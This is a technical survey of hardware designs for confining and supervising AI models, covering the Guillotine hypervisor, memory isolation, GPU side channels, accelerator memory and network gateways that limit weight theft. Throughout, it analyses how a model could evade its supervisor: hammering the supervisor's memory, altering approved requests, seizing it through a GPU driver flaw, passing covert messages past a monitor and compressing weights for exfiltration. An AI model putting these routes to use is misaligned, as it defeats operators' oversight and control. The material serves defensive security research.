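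In its note *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, Edera, which sells hypervisors, treats this simplification as the most valuable idea in the paper and is sceptical about most of the rest. Less code means fewer flaws and makes formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, more realistic. Mickens and colleagues want such a proof for the whole hypervisor and cite two existing systems, seL4 and mC2, as evidence that it is possible.

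However, Guillotine's hypervisor does work that many hypervisors leave to other software. The security cores operate every device, so they need a driver for each one. The hypervisor also includes the detector that looks for misbehaviour. Existing formal proofs cover small, carefully written kernels. A commercial GPU driver is much larger, and no one has a method for proving that a detector recognises misbehaviour. A realistic version would probably have a verified kernel surrounded by a lot of unverified code, and its security would depend on how well the kernel is protected from that code.

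### Why a bit flip should not reach the supervisor

Mickens and colleagues argue that separate memory is needed to block side channels and inspect the model. The separation should also protect the supervisor from Rowhammer. This is an inference from the design and from how DRAM works, and no one has tested it on hardware.

A Rowhammer attack repeatedly activates one row of memory to disturb rows close to it. When a security core has its own memory chips, a model core has no wires to them and cannot activate their rows. The model core can still hammer its own memory, but the disturbance travels through the silicon and wiring of a single chip and cannot reach another.

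Reserving part of a memory chip for the supervisor would be cheaper than giving it separate chips, but riskier. Rowhammer mostly affects the rows directly beside the hammered one, and manufacturers' defences cover up to four rows on each side. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect that spreads along the columns, the wires that connect cells in different rows. It caused bit flips across three neighbouring sections of a chip, up to 3,072 rows in all, so a gap of a few unused rows designed to stop Rowhammer would not have stopped it. Separate chips have separate columns, so they block both effects, and the designer does not need to know the chip's internal layout, which manufacturers rarely publish.

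A model might still try to make the security core hammer its own memory. Lin and colleagues mention an earlier attack, ThrowHammer, that worked over a network, which shows that an attacker need not run code on the victim's processor. In Guillotine, a model could try this by sending a stream of requests that makes the supervisor read the same rows repeatedly. The supervisor would have to activate one row about 380,000 times a second to reach even the lowest threshold measured on the A6000 before the next refresh. Its caches would absorb most repeated reads, and the limit on interrupts would reduce the rate further.

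That limit would have to count requests as well as interrupts, because a network port can queue many requests in the shared region and signal them all with one interrupt. A very small supervisor could avoid the problem by running entirely in SRAM, the type of memory used in caches, which does not store bits as charges that leak away.

### The shared region and the model's own memory

The protection does not cover memory that the model can reach. The input and output region is the most delicate part, because the supervisor has to read what the model writes there. Mickens and colleagues do not specify which chips hold this region. If it shared chips with the supervisor's private memory, the model cores would be wired to those chips and the adjacency argument would fail. The region therefore belongs on the model's chips or on chips of its own.

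Even when a request is in the right place in shared memory, its contents can change at any moment. A model could submit a harmless request, wait for the supervisor to approve it, and then alter it before the supervisor carries it out. This requires only an ordinary write, not Rowhammer. The standard remedy is for the supervisor to copy each request into private memory, check the copy and act only on the copy.

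The model's own memory is as exposed to Rowhammer as before. A program on the model cores could still flip bits in their page tables, in another program's data or in the approved code. The lock on executable pages does not prevent this, because it only blocks writes, and Rowhammer flips bits without writing to them. The supervisor could find such changes by pausing the core and comparing its code with a clean copy in private memory.

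For most AI models, though, the important data and code are in the GPU, which is where GPUBreach tampered with them. Guillotine's private bus connects to the model cores' DRAM, and the paper describes no similar connection to GPU memory. To check the GPU's code, a supervisor would have to read it through the ordinary device interface, and a GPU under an attacker's control could return a clean copy.

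This also limits some of the monitoring that Mickens and colleagues want. Security cores would examine each step of a model's computation and change it if necessary, for instance by steering the model's internal activity away from a harmful answer. But most of the inference runs on the GPU, so the intermediate results would be in GPU memory, and the supervisor could read them only if the GPU gave it access.

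### A GPU on the trusted side

Guillotine treats the GPU as a device behind the supervisor, like a disk or a network card. A model core sends GPU requests through a port, and a security core forwards them to the GPU.

Edera objects that this could create a serious bottleneck, and that the paper does not address the overhead. A rough calculation suggests that the overhead depends on how much the supervisor checks. At 50 tokens a second, a user receives one token every 20 milliseconds. In the Airlock prototype, a signal took about 10 microseconds to travel from one virtual machine to the other and back, so one exchange per token would add only 0.05 per cent. If the supervisor checked a thousand separate GPU commands per token, it would add 10 milliseconds, making each token take 50 per cent longer. Moving data through a supervisor can also reduce throughput. Abdollahi and colleagues measured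 a drop of 51 to 70 per cent on their network-style connections. Their prototype ran on a small Arm development board, so the figures give only a sense of scale.

The security problem is harder to fix. Because a security core operates the GPU, the GPU's driver has to run on the trusted side. Flaws in NVIDIA's driver let GPUBreach spread from the GPU to the host. According to Lin and colleagues, the driver used the message lengths it received from the GPU without checking them. A false length made the driver copy data past the end of a buffer and overwrite its own internal pointers, which let the attacker change data at chosen locations in the operating system's memory. The IOMMU did not prevent this because the CPU made the harmful write.

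If the same driver ran on a Guillotine security core, the harmful write would land in the supervisor's private memory. The missing wires would not prevent this, because the supervisor's own core would be doing the writing. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which covers the combination. The vulnerability seems to be the design's most serious weakness, because the attack would give the model control of the component meant to confine it.

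The attacker would first need to control the GPU, and a model that only produces text has no obvious way to do that. The supervisor could also refuse to run any GPU program that is not on an approved list, but that would rule out AI research in which agents write and test GPU programs, which they increasingly do. Using GPUs with memory that resists Rowhammer would not remove the risk. Lin and colleagues repeated the host takeover on a laptop GPU and a server GPU by simulating the bit flips, so the driver flaw would be just as useful to someone who gained control of the GPU by other means.

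They recommend that drivers treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy it into a separate buffer and check it before use. That would block this attack, but it would also mean reviewing a lot of code. For example, another buffer that the driver reads contains more than a dozen fields that the GPU fills in, and released versions of the driver don't check their limits.

Because the security cores operate the GPU, some of the data it transfers by DMA must go into memory that those cores can access. Mickens and colleagues do not specify which memory. If the GPU's buffers shared memory chips with the supervisor's private data, the GPU would have an electrical path to those chips, and an attacker who controlled the GPU might be able to hammer them. The buffers would therefore need their own chips, as the shared region does.

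### Security cores that already exist

Apple has put a security core in every iPhone since the 5s and in every Mac with an Apple processor. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the core protects encryption keys and biometric data even if an attacker has taken over the main operating system. Because it runs only its own small operating system, it blocks side channels that depend on sharing a core.

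The Secure Enclave uses a reserved region of the device's ordinary DRAM, so its memory is not private in Guillotine's sense. It encrypts everything it writes there and stores an authentication tag, a short code computed from the data with a secret key. It checks the tag on each read, and if the tag does not match, it stops accepting requests until the device restarts. A bit flip in this region would therefore shut down the Secure Enclave without giving an attacker control of it.

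That is a reasonable outcome for a component that guards keys, but it is not enough for a supervisor, because a workload that can shut down its supervisor can escape supervision. Guillotine deals with this by taking the model offline whenever the supervisor fails.

Memory encryption would be much weaker without an authentication tag. In *Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor*, Mandt, Solnik and Wang reverse-engineered early versions of Apple's security core in 2016. They found that the core had only 4,096 bytes of internal working memory, so it had to use external DRAM through a memory controller it shared with the main processor. It encrypted the data in that DRAM but did not check whether it had been changed, so anyone who could tamper with the memory chips could corrupt any 16-byte block undetected. Apple lists memory authentication for all chips from the A8 onward, so the missing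 check may apply only to the oldest version.

The Secure Enclave communicates much as Guillotine's security cores do. Mandt and colleagues describe a mailbox for eight-byte messages, interrupts to signal them, and shared buffers for anything larger. But the Enclave answers requests from the main processor rather than supervising it. Apple describes no way for the Enclave to pause the main processor or search its memory for signs of an attack. The Enclave shows that a separate security core can be cheap enough for a phone, but this is little evidence of what it would cost to check all of a server's traffic.

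In 2024, before Guillotine appeared, Bai, Li and colleagues described a processor closer to its design in *HyperTEE*. The processor manages enclaves, which are protected areas for confidential programs, on separate cores. These management cores can access all of the main memory and the devices, but the main cores cannot access the management cores' own memory or devices. The team tested the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another one. The extra hardware took up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area and slowed programs by about 2 per cent on average. One simple management core was enough for up to four main cores, and two more powerful ones were enough for 32 or 64.

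These are the best available figures for the overhead of separate cores, but a Guillotine supervisor would probably have more. The management cores in HyperTEE work only when a program creates an enclave, allocates memory or makes a similar request. They do not examine every network packet and GPU command, as a Guillotine supervisor would.

Separate management cores still leave a side channel open, because a program can measure how long they take to answer and try to work out what they are doing. Bai and colleagues designed HyperTEE to handle requests in a random order and on several cores at once, which makes the timing harder to interpret. A model could time the answers from Guillotine's ports in the same way, and Mickens and colleagues describe no countermeasure.

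HyperTEE also suggests a way to reduce the driver problem. Its device drivers can run in enclaves on the main cores, while the management cores only control which parts of memory each device can access. An attacker who took over such a driver would control the device but not the supervisor. In Guillotine, a driver core with its own memory could serve the same purpose, although the supervisor would then have to check that the driver core had carried out its commands.

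Bai and colleagues note that the management cores' "private" memory in HyperTEE can be a reserved part of the main memory, which the memory controller sets aside at start-up. This saves chips and still keeps software out, but it can remove the adjacency protection, because the supervisor's rows may lie next to rows that other programs can hammer. The design then has to rely on detecting bit flips, as Apple's does.

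| Design | Where the supervisor runs | Where its data sit | Effect of a bit flip in its data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | Separate cores | Separate DRAM | The model should be unable to cause one | Workshop paper |
| HyperTEE | Separate cores | Separate memory or part of main memory | Depends on which memory the builder chooses | FPGA prototype |
| Secure Enclave | Separate core | Encrypted region of shared DRAM | The core detects it and stops until restart | In Apple products |
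| Airlock | Shared cores | Protected region of shared DRAM | Outside the threat model | Prototype on an Arm board |

A supervisor inside the GPU could monitor the model's computation directly, but none of these designs puts it there. The hardware for this partly exists. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management cores on each GPU, and some of them form a processor with full access to the rest of the chip, including the memory controllers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a dedicated security processor for AI chips, either as a separate chip or as a block within a larger one, and suggests starting from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

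Besides full access to the GPU, a security core on it would need private memory and a connection to the host that the rest of the GPU cannot write to. In GPUBreach, the false messages sat in the queue that NVIDIA's existing management processor uses to talk to the driver, and the driver accepted them as genuine.

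## Separation on shared processors, memory and accelerators

Guillotine needs a new kind of processor, which would take years to design and manufacture. Operators could get part of the same separation sooner by giving each party its own processor cores or its own region of the memory chips, or by using an accelerator that keeps the host computer out of its memory. Some of these methods work on existing servers, and others need modest hardware changes. All of them leave some components shared, and researchers have measured leaks through several of those components.

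### Separate cores

A modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the guess is wrong it discards the results, but traces remain in its caches and internal buffers, and another program on the same core may be able to recover secrets from them. Recovering secrets this way is called a transient execution attack. The first two, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in 2018. *Quarantine* (Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues, 2023) counted 27 such attacks on Intel processors.

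Manufacturers and operating-system developers usually respond to each attack with a separate patch, and the slowdowns add up. In tests on an Intel server, the patches that Ubuntu Linux enables by default made basic operating-system operations take almost twice as long on average, and the simplest request to the operating system took eight times as long. Some attacks still worked because the complete fixes slow the system so much that developers leave them off.

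Quarantine, a modified version of Linux and its hypervisor, removes the sharing that these attacks depend on and needs no new hardware. It runs guests on one set of cores and the hypervisor on another. Only a small piece of non-sensitive hypervisor code stays on the guests' cores. Quarantine also partitions the last-level cache, which all the cores share. Cloud companies often keep different customers on different cores, but each guest still shares its core with the hypervisor, which holds the most valuable data on the machine.

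The design stops 24 of the 27 attacks and slows the team's operating-system benchmark by 11.2 per cent, far less than the default patches do. However, that benchmark is a poor guide to the slowdown on a server that mainly keeps GPUs busy. At least two of the 27 attacks take data from parts of the processor outside the cores, so separating the cores cannot stop them. Guests still send requests to the hypervisor, so an ordinary software flaw in it would remain dangerous.

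In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) removed the hypervisor from beneath the guests. They observed that Amazon and Microsoft already give most cloud customers whole cores and a fixed amount of memory, while separate cards increasingly handle the network and storage. This leaves the hypervisor little to do except keep guests apart, which simple hardware could do.

Each guest gets a slice of the machine, made up of a fixed set of cores, a range of memory and a share of the devices. A slice manager running on its own core allocates these resources and starts the guest. Hardware registers record which memory the guest's cores can reach, and then the registers lock. The guest runs at the highest privilege level with no software beneath it, but it cannot change the locked registers or interrupt another guest's cores. A secure reset makes a core available for the next guest. The slice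 manager can stop a guest but cannot read its data.

Core slicing blocks attacks that rely on sharing a core, including those by a hostile cloud company on a confidential virtual machine. Even when a virtual machine is confidential, the hypervisor normally controls its page tables and interrupts, so it can watch which pages the machine uses, or pause the machine after every instruction and measure what happened.

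Guests lose almost no performance because they run directly on the hardware. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which virtualisation consumed up to 30 per cent of CPU time in memory-intensive workloads, so some customers would gain speed. The main obstacle is hardware support. The team's secure prototype runs on RISC-V, an open processor design with suitable registers. Its prototype for x86, the design that Intel and AMD use, is for measuring speed and is not secure. Leaks between cores also remain a problem, which Zhou and colleagues leave to other defences.

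An earlier design, Omar and Khan's *IRONHIDE*, divides more of the hardware that cores share. It splits a processor into a secure and an insecure cluster, each with its own caches, memory regions and part of the on-chip network. Omar and Khan compared it with a design in which both kinds of program take turns on the same cores and the processor clears its caches and buffers at every switch. Programs ran about 2.25 times slower under that design than with no protection. IRONHIDE was 2.1 times faster than that design, which implies a slowdown of roughly 7 per cent compared with no protection. When two programs exchange messages often, as a model and its supervisor would, giving each its own cores slows them much less than clearing caches and buffers at every switch.

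### Separate regions of memory

Giving virtual machines separate cores does not stop Rowhammer, because their data can still occupy neighbouring rows of the same memory chip. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a modified hypervisor that controls where in the chips each virtual machine's data goes.

A DRAM bank consists of many blocks of rows, called subarrays. The circuitry between subarrays separates them electrically, so hammering a row in one should not flip bits in the next. The team could not read the subarray size from the memory, so it inferred the size by hammering rows and noting where the attack failed. On the team's Intel server, the attack failed at every multiple of 1,024 rows.

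Giving each virtual machine one subarray would be impractical. The memory controller spreads every page of data over many banks so that they can work in parallel, and losing this can slow some programs by more than 18 per cent. Siloz therefore takes one subarray from every bank and treats them as a group. On the test server, a group contained

192 banks × 1,024 rows × 8 KiB per row = 1.5 GiB.

Each virtual machine gets one or more whole groups, and the hypervisor has its own. Programs still use all the banks at once, and average performance stayed within 0.5 per cent of an unmodified system's. Older defences that leave unused guard rows between rows of data waste at least half of the memory they protect, and 80 per cent with four guard rows per data row.

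A virtual machine could still escape by flipping bits in the page tables that control which memory it can access. Siloz puts those tables in a small area surrounded by guard rows, using 32 rows per bank, or 0.024 per cent of the memory. Newer Intel and AMD processors can also check these tables for changes.

Siloz does not protect programs inside a virtual machine from each other, such as an AI agent's code and the model-serving software when an operator runs both in the same one. Virtual machines also still share every bank, and a bank can hold only one row open at a time. One guest should therefore be able to tell from its own delays when another is using the same bank, so this side channel probably remains.

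#### Does disturbance cross between subarrays?

Siloz depends on the claim that cells in one subarray cannot disturb cells in another. That claim held for Rowhammer, but not for the column effect that *ColumnDisturb* reports. Neighbouring subarrays share half of their columns through the amplifiers between them. Opening a row changes the voltage on every column it crosses, and if the voltage stays low for long enough, other cells on those columns lose charge. The effect reaches no further than the adjacent subarray on each side, because subarrays further away share no columns with the opened row. *ColumnDisturb* found the effect in all 216 DDR4 chips tested, and in four HBM2 chips.

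So Siloz's assumption doesn't hold for DRAM in general, but no one has yet shown a practical attack that exploits this. The main demonstration across three subarrays lasted 16 seconds with refresh switched off, which is 250 times the normal DDR4 refresh window. Within a normal window, flips appeared in only one of the tested modules, from Micron, at 85°C. At least four cells flipped, all in the same subarray as the hammered row and several hundred rows away from it, so Siloz would have kept the flips inside the attacker's own memory.

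However, the margin is shrinking. The time to the first flip fell by up to a factor of five between older and newer versions of the same manufacturer's chips. If flips across subarrays become possible in normal use, the hypervisor could leave one group empty between virtual machines, since the effect does not reach beyond the adjacent subarray. A virtual machine with 64 GiB would then need a 1.5 GiB buffer, about 2 per cent more memory. A virtual machine that fits in a single group would need twice as much memory.

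More frequent refreshing would also help but would greatly reduce memory throughput. For a large DDR5 chip, *ColumnDisturb* calculates that refreshing four times as often raises the share of throughput lost to refreshing from 10.5 to 42.1 per cent. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows more often would avoid most of that extra loss.

### Two tenants on one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into partitions, each with its own share of the hardware. It is meant to let customers who do not trust each other use the same card. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) measured what leaks between partitions on the GH200, a module that combines an NVIDIA CPU and GPU.

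The GPU in a GH200 can read the CPU's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. Hardware counters therefore record how often the GPU uses each region of CPU memory. By default, the driver moves a region's data into GPU memory after 256 accesses.

MIG does not partition the counters, and there are only a few hundred. When one tenant uses many regions, the hardware takes counters away from the other tenant's regions. Data in those regions then moves late or not at all. The driver also handles moves for every tenant, so work for one delays work for another. An ordinary user can detect both effects by timing memory accesses.

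The team used the driver's delays to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with around 90 per cent accuracy or more. The delays also let them estimate the length of the text the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Some information leaked even about a tenant using only the CPU. These leaks did not reveal the text or the model's weights.

Two cooperating programs can also use the counters to send each other hidden messages. The researchers reached about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5 per cent error rate. At that rate, copying a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take more than four years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. The leak therefore mainly endangers keys and other short secrets. It could also let a model that acts against its operator pass messages past a monitor that watches only the network.

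NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between processors. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. The operator of a public chatbot may lose little if another customer learns how long its prompts are, but a laboratory with an unreleased model might not want anyone to recognise the model.

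Separate GPUs reduce the problem but do not always remove it. *NVBleed* (Zhang and Marquez, 2025) found leaks through the connection between NVIDIA GPUs, some of them visible from a different virtual machine on Google's cloud. The researchers identified what a neighbour was rendering in a 3D graphics program, scoring above 88 per cent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. In a separate test, two cooperating programs on different GPUs exchanged more than 70,000 bits per second. Copying the same 70-billion-weight model at that speed would take about six months. Restricting access to performance counters and giving programs a less precise clock would make such measurements harder.

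### Accelerator memory that the host cannot read

Even when a GPU has a single tenant, the security of its data usually depends on the host. The host's driver can copy data out of GPU memory, so an intruder with administrator rights on the host can take the weights. Device-controlled memory is meant to prevent this. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can access, and software on the host cannot override those limits.

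The most complete published example is a design from Huawei and ETH Zurich. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, modified the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A, an accelerator for data centres. They treat the whole host as hostile, including its CPU, operating system and driver. A model runs as follows:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on an encryption key with the accelerator, which proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
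2. The host copies the encrypted model and the encrypted input into the accelerator's memory.
3. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator removes the host's access to those regions.
4. The accelerator checks that the programs it is about to run are the ones the model's owner approved, in the right order.
5. It decrypts the model and the input, and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the result with the user's key, and only then lets the host read that region.

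The accelerator removes the host's access before it decrypts the model. Otherwise, the host could copy the weights before losing access. If the accelerator fails to remove access, it stops.

Checking the order of the programs stops a hostile host from combining harmless operations, such as copying a block of memory, so that part of the model ends up in the output. Thiergart and colleagues call such a combination a composition attack and write that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. As a simpler remedy, they suggest merging many operations into a few large programs that someone has checked in advance.

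Encryption and checking added less than 0.1 per cent to the running time of most of the language models that Dhar and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 13 billion weights. For a very small model with short inputs, they added up to 16 per cent. These tests used one accelerator and one request at a time, whereas large models run on many accelerators that constantly exchange data. The SL5 draft would also require encryption on the links between accelerators, and *Ascend-CC* does not measure how much running time that would add.

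Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels and denial-of-service attacks. They also rule out sharing an accelerator between tenants, arguing that a large language model fills more than 90 per cent of its memory. Keeping tenants on separate accelerators avoids leaks like those found on the GH200.

#### NVIDIA's chips

Thiergart and colleagues report that the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs relies on a protected environment in the host's CPU to isolate memory and verify code. Dhar and colleagues describe the same dependence in the older H100. The GPU's security therefore depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine, which is open to the hypervisor attacks that core slicing is designed to stop. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection might reach the model without attacking the GPU.

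This arrangement would not meet the SL5 draft's requirements for systems that hold protected weights, because the accelerator itself must control the isolation, even against a host with full privileges. The assessment of Blackwell is from March 2026 and cites an NVIDIA paper from August 2025, so it may not apply to later chips. The SL5 draft recommends testing a sample of purchased accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read the protected memory. It also lists as an open question whether accelerators that meet its requirements will be available in time.

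#### Locking out the supervisor

An accelerator that works like Ascend-CC blocks supervisors on the host, as well as intruders, from reading its memory, so a Guillotine security core could not examine a model's intermediate results. The model's owner could possibly get around this by including a monitoring program in the list of approved programs, since the accelerator would then not run the model without it. However, the monitor would share the accelerator with the model, which gives up the separate hardware that Guillotine is meant to provide.

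Device-controlled memory keeps the host out of the accelerator, but it does not protect the host's driver from false messages sent by a compromised accelerator. GPUBreach used such messages to take over the host, so a secure server would need defences on both the host and the accelerator.

### Where a security processor could sit

A security processor close to the accelerator could supervise a model without relying on the host. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares several locations for such a processor. The paper is mainly about letting AI developers prove to outsiders how they have used their chips, but a processor that supervises a model needs much the same access as one that supports these proofs.

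| Location | What the processor could observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator chip | The state of the whole chip | Needs the chip's manufacturer and a long lead time |
| In the high-bandwidth memory | Weights and intermediate results | Memory makers are still developing suitable processors |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and accelerator memory through DMA | Does not see all the work inside a server directly |
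| On the server's control module | Power use, and possibly accelerator memory | Sits off the main data path, so an attacker can more easily fake its readings |

The accelerator chip is the best location for security because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to intercept and a thief cannot simply unplug the processor. The report estimates that adding new security hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for roughly three to four years after that. This second delay matters for an international agreement, which has to cover everyone's chips, but a company that only wants to protect its own models could replace its hardware as soon as the new chips were available.

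The network card is easier to change, because data-centre operators can already replace it with one from another manufacturer. In principle, it can also read an accelerator's memory by DMA. But NVIDIA's confidential mode, as the report described it in April 2025, blocks other companies' devices from doing this. An operator might therefore have to choose between hiding the model from the host and letting the network card inspect it, unless NVIDIA made an exception for trusted cards.

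A single security processor gives attackers a single target. Later in 2025, James Petrie, one of the report's two authors, proposed instead spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across each chip, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has an allowance that decreases with use. When the allowance runs out, the block stops that part of the chip.

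To renew the allowance, a block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs it, and the block checks the signature before it continues. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old approval. Running a stolen chip would require disabling most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie's paper is a design study and does not report a working chip.

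The blocks would be much harder to defeat by physical tampering than one processor, but they cannot tell one tenant from another or inspect a model's data. If a tenant flips bits in a neighbour's memory or a model misuses its network access, the chip keeps working as long as its approval is valid. The blocks would also add a new way to stop a service, because destroying all copies of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips.

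The two approaches could be combined. A security processor could watch the workload and report to the authoriser, which would renew the blocks' allowance only if the reports were satisfactory. If an attacker disabled the security processor, the chip would stop when its current approval ran out. Petrie suggests approvals that last several days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users. That might be short enough to make a stolen chip useless, but it would be far too long to stop a model that was already copying its weights.

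## Hardware gateways between a model and the network

An attacker who steals a model's weights over a network has to send them out of the cluster through a cable. An operator can put a device on that cable to limit what passes, and the limit can hold even after the attacker has taken over every server behind it. The device is a hardware gateway if it sits on the only path between the cluster and the outside network and the machines it guards cannot change its rules.

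The first condition is easy to miss because an AI server usually has several network connections: one for ordinary traffic, a faster one that links the accelerators, and one for its management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart the machine remotely. A gateway on the ordinary network achieves little if the management network also connects to the internet.

### Why a firewall on the host does not qualify

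A software firewall is a list of rules in the operating system's memory. The operating system checks each outgoing packet against the rules and drops any that they forbid. This works against ordinary programs, which can't edit the rules, but an administrator can edit them, and so can an intruder who gains administrator (root) access. GPUBreach and GPUThor both ended with the attacker having root access on the host, which is enough to delete the rules or send packets by a route that bypasses them.

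Moving the rules into the hypervisor protects them from a compromised guest, but they fail if the attacker escapes the guest. A hardware gateway has its own processor and memory. It takes its settings from a separate management network, though the simplest gateways have no settings.

Most gateways run code that an attacker could try to replace. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software because a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection also makes the device refuse older versions, which may have known flaws. Someone with physical access to the device can sometimes defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's power supply. These protections therefore work better against an intruder on the network than against one in the building.

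### Network cards with their own processors

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system. Cloud companies adopted DPUs largely to take networking and storage work off the main CPU. DPUs are useful for security because every packet crosses the card, so the card can store and enforce the traffic rules instead of the host.

Amazon's Nitro cards do this job in its cloud servers. They connect a customer's machine to the network and to storage, encrypt data and apply firewall rules. Amazon also rents out "bare metal" servers, where the customer controls the whole main processor from the start, with no hypervisor underneath. These servers are a demanding case for the second condition, but the network rules still apply because they run on the card.

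NVIDIA's BlueField is a commercially available DPU, and its settings determine whether it works as a gateway. In one mode, it is an ordinary fast network card controlled by the host. In another, the card's own cores control the traffic, but an administrator on the host can still reach the card through management interfaces, including one that loads new software onto it. A "zero-trust" mode closes those interfaces to the host. Without it, an intruder on the host may be able to change the card's traffic rules.

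A compromised DPU would also give an attacker a lot of power. It can often read and write the host's memory by DMA, and it usually runs a complete operating system with a lot of networking code. That code has to process messages from a host that may be hostile, and NVIDIA's GPU driver failed at a similar task in GPUBreach. GPUBreach doesn't show that Nitro or BlueField has the same flaw, but most public information about both comes from their makers, and outsiders cannot fully inspect either design.

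*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a stricter arrangement called an interlock. It puts a checking processor directly on the accelerator's data path, for instance in a modified network card, so the check does not depend on how the accelerator works internally. The processor could also limit how much data each accelerator sends.

### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no software there can send a signal back.

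The drawback of a one-way link is that ordinary network protocols need replies, because the sender normally waits for an acknowledgement and resends whatever went missing. A relay on the sending side therefore acknowledges the data itself, then transmits it with extra error-correcting bits or sends it several times. A second relay at the far end checks the data and passes it on, but it can't notify the sender if too much is missing.

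The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. An inward link lets an operator bring training data and software updates to the machines that hold the weights, and lets nothing out. An outward link can carry logs to a monitoring station while preventing an intruder there from sending commands back. However, an outward link doesn't prevent theft, because the weights can leave through it as fast as the fibre allows.

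A chatbot must receive questions and send answers, so it cannot run behind a single one-way link. An operator could install two, one in each direction, but together they allow two-way communication. One-way links are therefore more useful for importing data and collecting logs than for serving a model to the public.

### Guards that check content

A guard takes each message apart, checks it against a list of permitted formats, and forwards only what conforms. For example, it might accept only plain text of up to 8,000 characters with a valid request number. A stricter guard also rebuilds the message from scratch, which removes anything hidden in unused fields. Guillotine's security cores inspect each device request inside a server in a similar way.

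A thief can get past format checks by hiding stolen data in the wording of normal-looking answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a thief would have to do this if a provider checked the format of all its outgoing traffic.

A stronger guard would check whether the model would really have produced a given answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies this approach and recommends combining it with limits on outbound traffic. It also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message leaving the server must answer an incoming request. A thief would then need outside accounts to request and receive the stolen data, and identity checks would make those accounts harder to open.

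In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company had also begun to sign all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. It published no figures on how much hidden data could still get through.

Guards are more flexible than the other gateways but harder to trust. They need complicated software to interpret messages, some of which may come from machines that an attacker controls. A gateway can limit the volume of traffic without interpreting it.

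### Caps on outbound bandwidth

A model's weights are usually far larger than the text it writes in a day. A cap on outbound bandwidth therefore lets the answers through but makes copying the weights take a very long time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

The simplest way to cap the data rate is to use a slow link. A 10 Mbit/s Ethernet connection carries no more than that, whatever software the attached machines run. To enforce other limits, a gateway can keep a counter of permitted bits that refills at a fixed rate. Each packet reduces the count, and packets wait when it reaches zero. The circuit for this can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

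Suppose that a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is 8 trillion bits divided by the speed of the link:

- At 800 Gbit/s, a fast data-centre connection, it takes 10 seconds.
- At 1 Gbit/s, it takes 2.2 hours.
- At 1 Mbit/s, it takes about 93 days.

The operator cannot choose any speed it likes, because the answers need bandwidth too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, put a token at about 17 bits, which is enough to pick out one entry from a vocabulary of 100,277. A service that produces 100,000 tokens a second therefore needs

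100,000 × 17 bits = 1.7 Mbit/s,

and a thief who had the whole of that link could copy the weights in about 54 days. Sending the answers as ordinary text would take roughly twice the bandwidth, so even this cap assumes some efficiency.

A service that generates 100,000 tokens a second can serve only 2,000 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at once would require 850 Mbit/s, and an attacker could extract the weights at that rate in 2.6 hours. The operator could divide the service among 500 sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own 1.7 Mbit/s cap. This would slow an attacker who controlled one site, but an attacker who controlled all 500 could take a different piece of the model from each and still finish in 2.6 hours.

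#### Smaller weights and partial use of the link

Attackers can compress a model's weights before sending them out over the network. Brown and colleagues report that attackers could compress a model 16-fold or more, cutting the time needed to steal it from months to days. In their best-tested case, they reduced a model to 1.15 bits per weight, which would shrink one-byte weights about sevenfold. After some further training, the compressed model lost only 1.6 per cent on a test of general knowledge.

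| Outbound cap | 8 bits per weight | 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | 10 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1.7 Mbit/s | 54 days | 8 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days |

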